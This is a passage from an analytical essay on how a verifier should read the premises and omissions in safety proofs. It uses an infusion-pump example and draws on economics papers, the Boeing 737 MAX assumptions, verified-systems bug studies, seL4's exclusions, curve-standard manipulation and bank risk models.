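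Either custom can sustain itself. Suppose the regulator approves a pump if P(S) is at least 0.85. Where nobody covers tampering, P(S) is 0.89 for a pump whose proof omits it, so firms with a sound interface gain nothing from the extra work of covering it. The regulator approves all 100 pumps, including the 30 with a weak interface. Where 90% of firms with a sound interface cover tampering, P(S) is only 0.79 for a pump whose proof omits it, so a firm has to cover tampering to get approval. The regulator approves 63 pumps and refuses 37, including 7 with a sound interface. The regulator could end the first custom by raising its threshold to 0.90 or by issuing a list of threats that every proof must address.

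### A verifier that is unaware of the threat

These figures assume that the regulator knows intruders exist. Economists distinguish being uncertain about something from being unaware of it. A regulator that is uncertain about the interface assigns a probability of 0.30 to its being weak. A regulator that is unaware of wireless attacks assigns no probability to this, because it has never considered the question. It would put P(S) at 0.95 whatever other firms did, and would not notice that anything was missing.

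*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) works this out for a seller whose product has a quality rating. A buyer who knows that ratings exist can treat a missing one as bad news, which drives unraveling. The paper assumes that a buyer who has never heard of ratings keeps his original opinion when the seller shows nothing. Any seller whose rating implies below-average quality then does better to stay silent, so unraveling fails.

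The pump case is worse in one respect, because even a firm with an excellent interface gains nothing by mentioning tampering, unless it wants to make a competitor's pump look worse. A regulator unaware of tampering already treats every interface as sound. The buyer, by contrast, starts by assuming average quality, so a seller with a good rating still gains by showing it.

A prover may volunteer more to a verifier who already knows more. Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, models a financial expert who knows of more possible states than an investor does. The expert reveals all of them to an investor who already knows of many, but only some or none to an investor who knows of few. The less aware investor tends to delegate more projects to the expert, which gives the expert a stronger reason to keep her unaware. If pump firms behave similarly,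 a regulator that can already list most of the ways a pump fails is more likely to hear about the rest.

A firm that does bring up a new threat also reveals something about itself. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper study a buyer who has not conceived of some of the costs a supplier might have. If the supplier makes her aware of such costs, she has to consider that the supplier might have them and also ask what kind of supplier would have mentioned them.

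The experimental evidence for this theory is mixed. In *Disclosure under Unawareness*, Li and Schipper had sellers disclose verifiable information about a good with two dimensions of quality. Some buyers were uncertain about both dimensions, while others were uncertain about one and unaware of the other. The results fitted the prediction that disclosure unravels only when buyers are aware of both. But a closer look showed that the difference arose because sellers naively mentioned the unfamiliar dimension and confused buyers, which is not the theory's explanation.

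A verifier who knows about the omitted threat may still draw the wrong inference. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments with a single known attribute, senders often withheld bad news and receivers stayed too optimistic about what they hadn't seen.

A regulator can suspect that it has overlooked something without knowing what. If one in fifty approved pumps has failed for a reason that no model included, the regulator can lower P(S) by about 0.02 for each new pump. This correction is the same for every firm, so it can't single out the firm that left something out on purpose.

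### Which causes the prover mentions

Omissions can also mislead a verifier about what causes what. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) models a sender who knows the true causal relations among many variables and chooses which to disclose. The receiver sees accurate data on those variables and never considers that there may be others. A "sophisticated" receiver accepts a causal claim only if every causal model that fits the disclosed data includes it.

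Their main example concerns a business school that wants an employee to believe an MBA raises pay. Suppose it doesn't. Ability and social skills both make people more likely to take an MBA and to earn more, and job experience also raises pay. The school never mentions ability or social skills, and persuades the employee as follows:

1. The employee sees that people with MBAs earn more. The degree may raise pay, or high earners may choose to take the degree.
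2. The school discloses data on job experience. Experience turns out to have no correlation with having an MBA.
3. Among people on the same pay, however, experience and MBAs are correlated. Someone with little experience must have some other reason for earning so much.
4. If high pay led people to take MBAs, experience would be correlated with MBAs in the whole population, because experience raises pay. The data rule this out.
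5. The only model of the three variables that fits is one in which experience and the MBA both raise pay.

Every fact the school disclosed was true, and the employee made no mistake with the data she had. Her employer tries to correct her by pointing out that ability affects both pay and education. But among people of equal ability, MBAs and pay are still correlated because of social skills, so she still believes in a direct link. The correlation disappears only when she controls for both common causes, which requires the employer to disclose both.

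Burkovskaya and Starkov prove a general version of this asymmetry. If suitable variables exist, a sender can establish a causal link by disclosing one or two of them. To refute a link between two variables that merely share causes, the sender has to disclose enough variables to account for every source of their correlation, and there may be arbitrarily many. Burkovskaya and Starkov suggest this asymmetry is why the belief that immigration raises crime persists although causal studies find no overall effect. But the sender's power is limited. If higher pay really did cause people to take MBAs, no selection of variables could convince a sophisticated receiver of the opposite.

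The pump firm could use the same method to support a premise. Suppose it assumes that a new alarm prevents overdoses and offers hospital data as evidence. Hospitals with more nurses per patient buy the alarm more often and also have fewer overdoses. The firm adds data on patients' weight, which affects overdoses but is unrelated to which hospitals bought the alarm. A regulator that has never considered staffing would conclude that the alarm works. A critic would have to identify staffing and every other common cause to show that it doesn't.

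Unlike the receiver in this model, a real regulator can run an experiment, such as giving the alarm to hospitals chosen at random, and can ask why the firm picked those variables. General suspicion helps less because, as Burkovskaya and Starkov point out, someone who allows for unseen variables can explain any data by a hidden common cause. The data can occasionally show that one exists. If the employee also learned the results of a lottery for MBA scholarships, no model using only the variables she knew about would fit the data. She could then infer that education and pay have a hidden common cause, though not what it is.

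### The Boeing 737 MAX

A declared assumption can conceal an undeclared one. The US accident investigator's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) describes how this happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The airplane's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of the two sensors measuring the airplane's angle to the oncoming air was enough to activate it.

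Boeing's safety assessment was not a machine-checked proof, but its conclusion also depended on premises. Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a less severe class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and this class determined the safety requirements the system had to meet. The classification relied on pilots responding correctly and in time. Four of the assumptions were:

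- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counteract it with the normal flight controls, without a specific procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have moved it, without simulating a faulty sensor. In flight, a false sensor reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and made the control column shake to warn of a stall. Boeing had written down its assumptions about pilots, but the assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include these warnings. The test therefore assumed, in effect, that nothing else would distract the pilots.

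On October 29, 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the other. The stabilizer automatically pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the airplane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had landed the same airplane safely on its previous flight, despite the same fault, by cutting off the electric trim after several nose-down inputs. On March 10, 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 disagreed by about 59°, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. Working from preliminary accident information, the NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

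Before the accidents, a regulator could have inferred very little from Boeing's choice of these assumptions. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same ones for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permitted them. An assumption that a firm uses for every airplane is almost no evidence about a particular one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

A regulator could have learned more by examining the premise. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no methods were available to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the processes for determining and validating how people respond to failures needed to improve. A regulator that asked which failures the simulator test reproduced would also have found that it reproduced none of the possible causes.

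Habit best explains the assumptions about pilots, since Boeing used them everywhere and the FAA accepted them. Boeing said the simulator test focused on how pilots responded regardless of the cause, which suggests that it limited the test deliberately but perhaps overlooked what this left out. The NTSB's report does not examine Boeing's motives, so it leaves open whether commercial interest played a part. Commercial interest can also sustain a habit, because a manufacturer has little reason to question a convenient assumption that its regulator already accepts.

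### Three verified distributed systems

Commercial interest is less likely to explain gaps in research software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several computers and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages get lost.

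The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols the computers use to coordinate, and found none. Of the 555 bugs they sampled from the records of four unverified systems, 12 were protocol errors. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, although Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and in everyday use.

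Several of the bugs came from events that the developers had left out of their models or specifications:

- Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.
- Verdi erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new copy, so a crash between the two steps lost data.
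- A Verdi server could run out of stack memory and crash if another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The code that failed came from a verified program, but the verification did not consider memory use.
- IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers disabled its protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

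A careful verifier could have found the Chapar problem without considering the developers' motives. The developers replied that their guarantee holds if the communication properties stated in their formal semantics hold. The verifier could have read that premise, seen that the code used UDP, and concluded that the premise was false.

The Verdi memory failure was harder to infer from the omission. Fonseca and colleagues thought it was unclear how to verify resource use in any distributed system. When hardly anyone in a field can cover a threat, leaving it out is weak evidence about any one system, as in the last row of the pump table. A verifier would have had to treat running out of memory as an open risk for every distributed system.

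IronFleet's developers said they already knew that the specification lacked the exactly-once guarantee. It was missing because their definition of linearizability, the consistency property they had proved, did not include it. Someone who expected the guarantee, as people usually do from such libraries, could still have been misled. The developers later added a comment to the code to clarify the difference in definitions.

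Nothing in the study suggests that any of the three teams hid a known flaw. The order of Verdi's disk operations looks like an oversight, and ignoring memory use looks like a habit of the field. The teams gained from presenting a verified system, but this gave them no obvious reason to prefer UDP or to erase files in the wrong order.

Fonseca and colleagues also found a way to detect some omissions without knowing what to look for. Their tool disables parts of a program at random and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not require whatever the disabled code was for. On three IronFleet functions, the tool averaged 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to reproduce the exactly-once gap. The method works only if the program includes a protection that the specification doesn't require, so it would miss a threat that neither of them dealt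 with.

### seL4's declared boundary

The developers of the seL4 kernel list what their proofs leave out. The list includes assembly code, boot code, timing channels, and devices with direct memory access, which can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver for one of these devices could overwrite the kernel. The proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly, and the developers tell users that they must verify the drivers for the proofs to still apply. A reader who has never heard of direct memory access learns that the threat exists and what to do about it, and could not have worked out either from the developers' silence.

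The list also shows one place where the proof relies on human judgement. Virtual memory affects how the kernel reaches its own data, and the developers had to work out for themselves which conditions make their model of memory accurate. They write that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

According to an earlier version of the seL4 page, the developers chose their assumptions to fit the limited scope and resources of a research project. Their later work supports this. The summary of the original paper, *seL4*, included a correct compiler among the assumptions. The developers have since added automatic tools that check the compiled code on some processor types, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. They had also proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a precise specification, and they argue that it is possible in theory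 to eliminate all the specific assumptions on the list.

The exclusion of timing channels from the seL4 kernel's confidentiality proof shows how a verifier should read an exclusion that is both declared and customary. A timing channel may let an attacker learn a secret from how long an operation takes. The Australian research organisation NICTA (2013) stated in the opening summary of its slides on the proof that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". The developers describe such limits as standard for proofs about information flow, so this exclusion is weak evidence that seL4 is worse than other kernels.

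The developers say that channels exist outside their model, so a verifier doesn't need to infer this. The premise "the model contains every channel" has a probability of zero, so the bound P(S) ≥ P(A) guarantees nothing about secrecy in general. Someone who needs protection against timing attacks has to get that assurance elsewhere.

The developers want people to use seL4, so they deserve credit for disclosing a premise they know to be false. But people can list only the exclusions they have thought of. The seL4 paper acknowledges that users may expect behaviour from the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. The completeness of the list is another premise, which nobody can check by reading the list.

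## Premises selected from many that were tried

The pump firm can state every premise in its proof without saying how many other sets of premises it tried. Suppose its engineers kept building models of the pump, each with different premises about the sensor, the motor and the nurses, until they could prove S from one. The regulator sees only the last model. A proof checker would accept the proof whether it came from the first attempt or the twentieth, but a proof from the twentieth is much weaker evidence that the pump is safe.

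### How a search weakens the evidence

If a pump is unsafe, any valid proof of S must have at least one false premise. A firm searching for such a proof is therefore searching, knowingly or not, for a false premise that the regulator will accept.

Suppose the regulator can't check the premises and starts by giving the pump a 50% chance of being safe. A firm with a safe pump always ends up with a proof. An unsafe pump passes under each model with probability 0.1, independently of the other models. If the firm tries N models, an unsafe pump passes under at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9^N, so the likelihood ratio of a proof is

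1 / (1 − 0.9^N).

| Models tried | Chance that an unsafe pump passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety, given a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.14 | 53% |
| 30 | 96% | 1.04 | 51% |

A proof that took thirty attempts provides almost no evidence here. The bound P(S) ≥ P(A) still holds, so after 20 attempts the premises that finally worked also have a probability of at most 0.53, however plausible they would have looked on their own.

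The regulator usually doesn't know how many models the firm tried. If it thinks 1, 10 and 20 are equally likely, an unsafe pump passes with an average probability of 0.54, and a proof raises the probability of safety to about 65%.

Trying several models isn't misconduct. If a safe pump passed under each model only half the time, a firm that tried one model would fail to show that half of its safe pumps were safe, while a firm that tried ten would fail for only about one in a thousand. The number of attempts, like the choice of premise, matters little if the regulator can check the final premises almost completely.

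### When the attempts are related

The figures in the table assume that the models pass or fail independently. If the 20 models differ only in details that don't affect the proof, an unsafe pump passes under all of them or none, and the likelihood ratio stays at 10. If they fall into four groups whose members always pass or fail together, the firm has in effect made four attempts. The ratio is then 2.9, and the probability that the pump is safe is 74%.

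Dependence can also make a search more damaging. Suppose a pump can have any of ten equally common faults, and each unsafe pump has exactly one. The firm tries ten models, each of which omits a different fault. Each model still passes only 10% of unsafe pumps, but every unsafe pump passes the model that omits its fault, so the ratio is 1.

Engineers also learn from failed attempts. If a failed proof produces a counterexample in which the sensor reads 6% low, they can assume an error of at most 5% and try again. A firm that revises its premises this way may need only three or four attempts to reach a proof that would otherwise take 20, so even an accurate count of its attempts could understate how much it searched.

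### Elliptic curves and natural-looking constants

The regulator might take some comfort from a premise that looks natural, such as a round limit of 1%. A firm that had fitted its premise to the proof might be expected to assume an odd figure such as 1.37%. Cryptographers have relied on similar reasoning when choosing the constants in a standard.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, two people derive a secret key from points on a mathematical curve. They need to use the same curve, and they normally take it from a published standard. Standards exclude the curves that researchers know how to attack. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) write as if they were advising a saboteur who sets the standard and secretly knows of a further weakness.

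*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) explains that if the weakness affects a fraction ε of the curves that the public considers secure, a designer who can choose among N acceptable curves can find a weak one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. This is the pump calculation with ε in place of 0.1, and it also assumes independence. The probability rises with the number of curves the public would accept.

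Some standards generate a curve by putting a seed through a hash function, which prevents the designer from choosing a particular curve directly. But the designer can try one seed after another until one produces a weak curve. Anyone can confirm that the published seed produces the published curve, but they can't tell how many seeds the designer discarded. Bernstein and colleagues ran such a search and found that obtaining a curve with a very unusual property takes little computing power.

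A stricter approach is to start from a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number", a familiar constant that the designer apparently had no freedom to adjust. The hash function MD5 uses the sines of the whole numbers from 1 to 64, SHA-1 uses square roots, SHA-2 uses cube roots, and the Brainpool curves use e. Bernstein and colleagues predict that the public would accept cos(1) just as readily, and they built an example curve from it. They could generate millions of curves from only 17 constants and their reciprocals by also varying other steps of the Brainpool procedure in plausible ways. Plausible variations on a Microsoft procedure gave hundreds of thousands. Jean-Philippe Aumasson later posted a program that generates nearly 2 million such constants.

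If the public would accept any of a million curves, a saboteur has about a 63% chance of finding one with a weakness that affects one curve in a million. An innocent designer would nearly always offer a natural-looking justification, so such a justification favours innocence by a likelihood ratio of only about 1/0.63, or 1.6. If the public would accept only ten curves, the saboteur's chance would be about one in 100,000, and a natural-looking justification would be excellent evidence of innocence. The regulator should therefore ask how many other premises would have looked equally natural.

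The firm may have many premises to choose from for the pump. It could assume a sensor error of at most 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. It could average the error over a second, a minute, an hour or a whole treatment, specify one of three temperature ranges, and measure the error relative to the reading or to the full scale. These options give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 premises, and the firm could defend any of them in a sentence. The firm also has an easier task than the saboteur, who must know of a secret weakness, because it only needs to run its proof software to see which premises work.

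None of this is evidence that anyone rigged a particular standard. Bernstein and colleagues say they are not reviewing which standards have been sabotaged, and they used artificial properties in place of real weaknesses. They also relied on judgement to estimate what the public would accept, and say that refining the estimate would take psychological experiments. A natural-looking premise is weak evidence that the prover chose it innocently, but it isn't evidence of rigging.

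### Models chosen to fit known data

A firm can also search for an interpretation of test data that makes its premise look true. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who can't change the data but can propose a model for interpreting it. In Bayesian persuasion, by contrast, the sender supplies the information and the receiver already knows how to interpret it.

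In their main example, an investor considers backing an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. In the true model, every start-up has the same unknown chance of success, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. Under this model, the probability that the sixth start-up succeeds is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count. Under the entrepreneur's model, the probability is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

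The investor adopts whichever model makes the actual record more probable, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a better fit. With θ as the chance of success, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is

- true model: ∫(1 − θ)²θ³ dθ = 1/60, or 1.7%
- "this time is different": ∫(1 − θ)² dθ × ∫θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3%.

The false model fits five times as well, so the investor believes it.

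The pump firm could make the same argument about its sensors. If the first two batches had errors above 1% and the next three did not, the firm could say its supplier fixed a problem after the second batch. This would raise the probability that the next batch satisfies A2 from 57% to 80%, and the proof of S from A2 would be valid either way.

The false model fits so well partly because the entrepreneur chose the date of the change after seeing the record. The change could have come after any of the first four start-ups. If the investor treats these four dates as equally likely, the probability of the record given a change at some date is only 3.8%, 2.3 times its probability under the true model. If she also thinks that only one entrepreneur in ten changes in this way, the record raises her probability of a change to about 20%, and she predicts success with a probability of 61% instead of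 80%.

#### The trade-off between fit and movement

A persuader can't make the receiver believe just anything, because a model that moves her beliefs a long way must fit the data badly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a state after seeing the data is

prior probability × P(data | state) / fit,

where the fit is the probability of the data averaged over all states. Since P(data | state) is at most 1, the new probability can't exceed the prior divided by the fit. To win, the persuader's model must also fit at least as well as the receiver's default model. The most the receiver can come to believe is therefore the prior divided by the fit of the default.

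Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker selling an investment fund that had high returns last year. The client thinks 20% of funds are good, and he will invest if the probability that this one is good reaches 50%. By default, he thinks good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad funds 25% of the time, so he expected high returns with probability 35% and now thinks the fund is good with probability 43%. If the broker claims that good funds always have high returns and bad funds never do, high returns had a probability of only 20%, and the client finds the claim too good to be true. If she says instead that bad funds have high returns nearly 19% of the time, that probability rises to 35%, and her model fits as well as his. He then puts the probability that the fund is good at 0.20/0.35, or 57%, and invests. If he had thought only 10% of funds were good, no model could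 have persuaded him.

The limit is loose when the default model fits badly. The start-up record has a probability of only 1/60 under the true model, so the entrepreneur can bring an investor who is open to any model to 99%. To do this, the entrepreneur would have to claim that the best one-sixtieth of entrepreneurs always fail twice and then succeed three times, and that no one else ever does. This claim is absurd, but it fits the record exactly as well as the true model does.

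#### Naive and skeptical receivers

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a naive receiver. She doesn't think of models herself, has no prior opinion about which are plausible, and ignores both the persuader's interests and the fact that the persuader chose the model after seeing the data. They consider this broadly realistic, though experiments are needed to test whether real audiences behave this way.

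In an extension, a skeptical receiver multiplies the fit of any self-serving model by 1 − σ, where a higher σ means more skepticism. In the fund example, a σ above 12.5% stops the client from investing. In the start-up example, the false model fits so much better that the receiver adopts it unless σ exceeds 80%. But a very skeptical receiver also rejects accurate models when they happen to suit the persuader.

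The extension corrects for the persuader's motive but still not for the search. Its discount is the same whether the persuader considered two models or two thousand, whereas the discount in the pump calculation grows with the number of attempts. The investor who averaged over four dates did correct for the search, and she only needed to know how many dates were possible, not what the entrepreneur wanted.

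New data can show that a model was chosen to fit the old data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam examine the 11 companies in Jim Collins's business book *Good to Great*, which he picked because their shares had begun to outperform the market. Over the 30 years he studied, a model in which the companies changed halfway fits the returns 8 times as well as one in which they didn't. Once nearly 20 years of later returns are added, it fits 25% worse than the model without a change.

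### Models prepared for every result

Announcing an interpretation before the data arrive doesn't help if the persuader can announce several. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) describes a politician who tells voters before an election that the system is fair, but also spreads a theory that it is rigged against him. Once the result is reported, each voter adopts whichever story fits it better.

Suppose a voter thinks the politician has a 70% chance of being the rightful winner. The reported result is right nine times in ten under the first story and wrong nine times in ten under the second. If the report says he won, the first story fits better, because it gave that report a 66% chance and the second gave it 34%. The voter then becomes 95% sure that he is the rightful winner. If the report says he lost, the second story fits better by the same margin, and she again becomes 95% sure that he is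 the rightful winner. If she had only one story, her possible conclusions would average out to her initial 70%, like the judge's in the courtroom example.

Aina shows that the persuader still faces limits, since each story must fit its own result better than the other stories do. With two states and two possible results, the limits disappear if the receiver initially gives each state a 50% chance. Two stories that each make her certain of a state after a different result then fit both results with probability 1/2, and Aina assumes that she settles such ties in the persuader's favour. If she initially gives a state a 30% chance, a story that makes her certain of that state after one result fits that result with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. After either result, she therefore adopts the story intended for the other one.

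Before an inspection, the pump firm could say that a measured error below 1% would reflect how the sensor performs in hospitals, and that a larger error would probably mean someone had set up the test bench badly. If the regulator accepted both statements, no test result could count against the firm's premise.

### Hidden experiments

The naive receiver never considers what else the sender tried. In two recent economic models, the receiver does consider this but doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run.

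*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) models a sender who runs all its experiments in private and discloses only the results it chooses. The paper's first example has almost the same structure as the pump calculation. A buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad and will adopt it only if the probability that it is good is at least 75%. Suppose half of all sellers can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on. A good product always passes. The seller repeats the same test as often as it can and shows the buyer one passing result if it gets any.

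In equilibrium, the seller uses a test that a bad product passes 20% of the time. If every seller ran the test only once, a pass would mean that the product is good with probability 1/1.2, or 83%. But some sellers had several attempts, so a third of bad products pass at least once, and the buyer correctly lowers the probability to 75%. If sellers could run ten tests on average, they would need a test that bad products fail about 95% of the time. In the pump example, a regulator who wants a likelihood ratio of 10 after 20 independent attempts can let each model pass only about one unsafe pump in 190, compared with one in ten for a single attempt.

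The buyer is not fooled, but like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, he gains nothing from the test. Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender often does as well with hidden experiments as by committing publicly to one experiment. This holds if the sender can always run at least one experiment and cares only about what the receiver does. In the product example, the result doesn't hold if there is any chance that the seller can't run a test. A seller with a good product and no test would have to stay silent, and the buyer would treat that seller like one whose product had failed.

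A disclosed result can even favour the less likely state. In another of their examples, the sender runs three experiments, one of which privately reveals the truth, and then discloses whichever of the other two results suits it. The receiver correctly infers that one state is more likely, although the disclosed result by itself favours the other.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, assume that the sender's first experiment is public and any later ones are secret. If the receiver knows that the sender can run exactly three secret experiments, secrecy does no harm, because the sender can prove it is hiding nothing by running three uninformative ones and disclosing them all. A firm that searches for premises can't prove this unless the regulator knows how many premises it had the time and computing power to try.

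When the number of experiments is unknown, the receiver may have to distrust silence. In one example, the receiver's action is worth 0, 2 or 3 to the sender, depending on whether the probability of the good state is below 1/3, between 1/3 and 2/3, or above 2/3. Suppose the public experiment leaves the probability at 1/2, which is worth 2. A sender that can run another experiment will secretly find out the truth and disclose it only if it is good. If half of all senders can do this, silence lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/3, the edge of the range in which the sender gets nothing. This hurts even senders that had no further experiment to run, because the receiver can't distinguish them from senders hiding a bad result.

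A regulator that only approves or refuses may not have this problem. Once the public experiment has brought the firm to the threshold for approval, the firm gains nothing from further experiments, so the regulator needn't infer anything from its silence. Dai and colleagues also show that if there is no limit to how many experiments the sender might be able to run, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver always assumes the worst that the evidence allows, so the sender reveals everything at the start. This resembles unraveling, but other equilibria may exist in which the sender reveals less.

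The two papers differ about how often secrecy hurts the sender, partly because they allow the receiver different beliefs after unexpected evidence. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, a receiver who unexpectedly sees proof that the state is good may still act as if it were bad, so the sender isn't tempted to look for such proof. A regulator with conclusive test results would be unlikely to do that. When Arieli and Stewart require beliefs to respect the evidence, and the sender cares only about the receiver's action, their condition matches that of Dai and colleagues.

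### Reporting every reasonable choice

Statisticians face the same problem when they prepare data for analysis, because they can often make each decision in several defensible ways. Short and colleagues (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers rarely have a strong theoretical reason for these choices. If a researcher reports only one combination of choices, readers can't tell how much the result depends on it. Steegen and colleagues (2016) propose in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that researchers repeat the analysis for every reasonable combination and report all the results.

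Steegen and colleagues demonstrate this on a study of 275 women by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius. The study reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships, with a p-value of 0.012 (the usual cut-off is 0.05). The researchers had to decide which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, whether a woman who is dating one partner is single, and whom to exclude for irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Where they could, Steegen and colleagues took alternatives from the research group's earlier papers. The alternatives gave 180 combinations of choices, or 120 after inconsistent ones were removed.

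Only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result, about the proportion expected by chance if there were no effect. The analyses use data from the same women, so they aren't independent tests. But a reader who had seen only the published analysis couldn't have known how unusual it was.

Full reporting would help the pump regulator in the same way. Suppose the firm tries ten models, and each independently yields a safety proof with probability 0.5 if the pump is safe and 0.1 if it is unsafe. If the regulator learns only that the firm found at least one proof, the likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe is about 1.5. If it learns that exactly five of the ten models yielded proofs, the ratio is about 165. If it learns that only one did, the ratio is about 1/40, so the full report is strong evidence that the pump is unsafe, even though the proof alone slightly favored safety.

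Unlike a statistical result, a single valid proof from true premises settles the matter even if the firm found no proof from any of the other 119, so the regulator shouldn't weigh the number of successes against the number of failures. The report is mainly useful for showing which premises the conclusion depends on, and therefore which ones to test. Another difference is that a proof allowing for a 5% sensor error also covers 2% and 1%, so the firm needs to report only the weakest premises from which it found a proof and the weaker ones it tried without success.

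The firm would still decide which premises count as reasonable. Steegen and colleagues acknowledge that their 120 combinations are only part of a larger set. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can selectively add or omit options, and proposes crowdsourcing the analysis as a more principled approach. A pump firm that drew up its own list could fill it with minor variations on the premise that worked, and the report would make a fragile proof look robust.

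## How interested parties choose assumptions and how audiences respond

The pump examples use invented figures for how often firms with good and bad sensors choose each premise. In banking and medicine, researchers have measured how a stake in the results affects what people get from their models, either by checking those results against what later happened or by comparing interested analysts with others. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether audiences allow enough for a speaker's interest. These studies concern statistical models and disclosed facts, not the premises of formal proofs, so a verifier of proofs can use them only by analogy.

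### Banks that estimate the risk of their own loans

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Banks usually want to hold less of it. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Lower estimates reduced the amount of capital the bank needed. Here the bank is the prover, the supervisor is the verifier, and the estimate is an assumption used to calculate how much capital is enough.

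Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted this approach, using loan records from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates of default rates affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for those in portfolios still awaiting approval. The banks reported estimates for both groups. For loans where the estimates affected capital, the estimated default rate averaged 1.8%, while the actual rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0% depending on the year. For the other loans, the estimated rate averaged 2.6%, and the actual rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%.

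The two groups of borrowers might have differed, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had a loan of each kind from different banks, where both banks were estimating the same probability. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. Correcting the median estimate for this gap would raise the capital required for that loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

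Banks had most to gain from lowering estimates that were already low, because the capital requirement rises steeply at first and then levels off. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by the bank's estimate and calculated the capital required for unsecured lending:

| Bank's estimate of the default probability | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
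|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Both the lowest and the highest estimates of default rates were too low. Random error in honest estimates would explain the first result, since the lowest estimates would include many that were too low by chance, but it would have made the highest estimates too high. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year than better capitalised banks did. Capital requirements based on actual default rates would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher than those based on the banks' estimates.

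The main confounder is the order in which portfolios moved to the new rules, because banks might have pushed to start with those for which their models gave the most favorable results. That order could not explain why, among loans that had already moved, estimates were lower at banks with less capital.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made a similar comparison among banks sharing the same syndicated loan. Banks with less capital again reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. These banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in loan prices than those of better capitalised banks, which suggests their estimates contained less information.

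### How an approved model can give a biased estimate

The bias in the German estimates may not have come from the assumptions that supervisors approved. A bank could not change an approved model without permission, and its estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when their loans moved to the new rules. The bias was concentrated in new lending. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual default rates than estimates for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

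Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have stopped recording unfavourable "soft" information. The models could take account of a loan officer's judgement of a company's management or competitive position, for example. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't. A supervisor could therefore have found a well-designed model whose estimates were still too low. A pump firm could similarly use a respected method to estimate sensor error but feed it only records from its most careful technicians.

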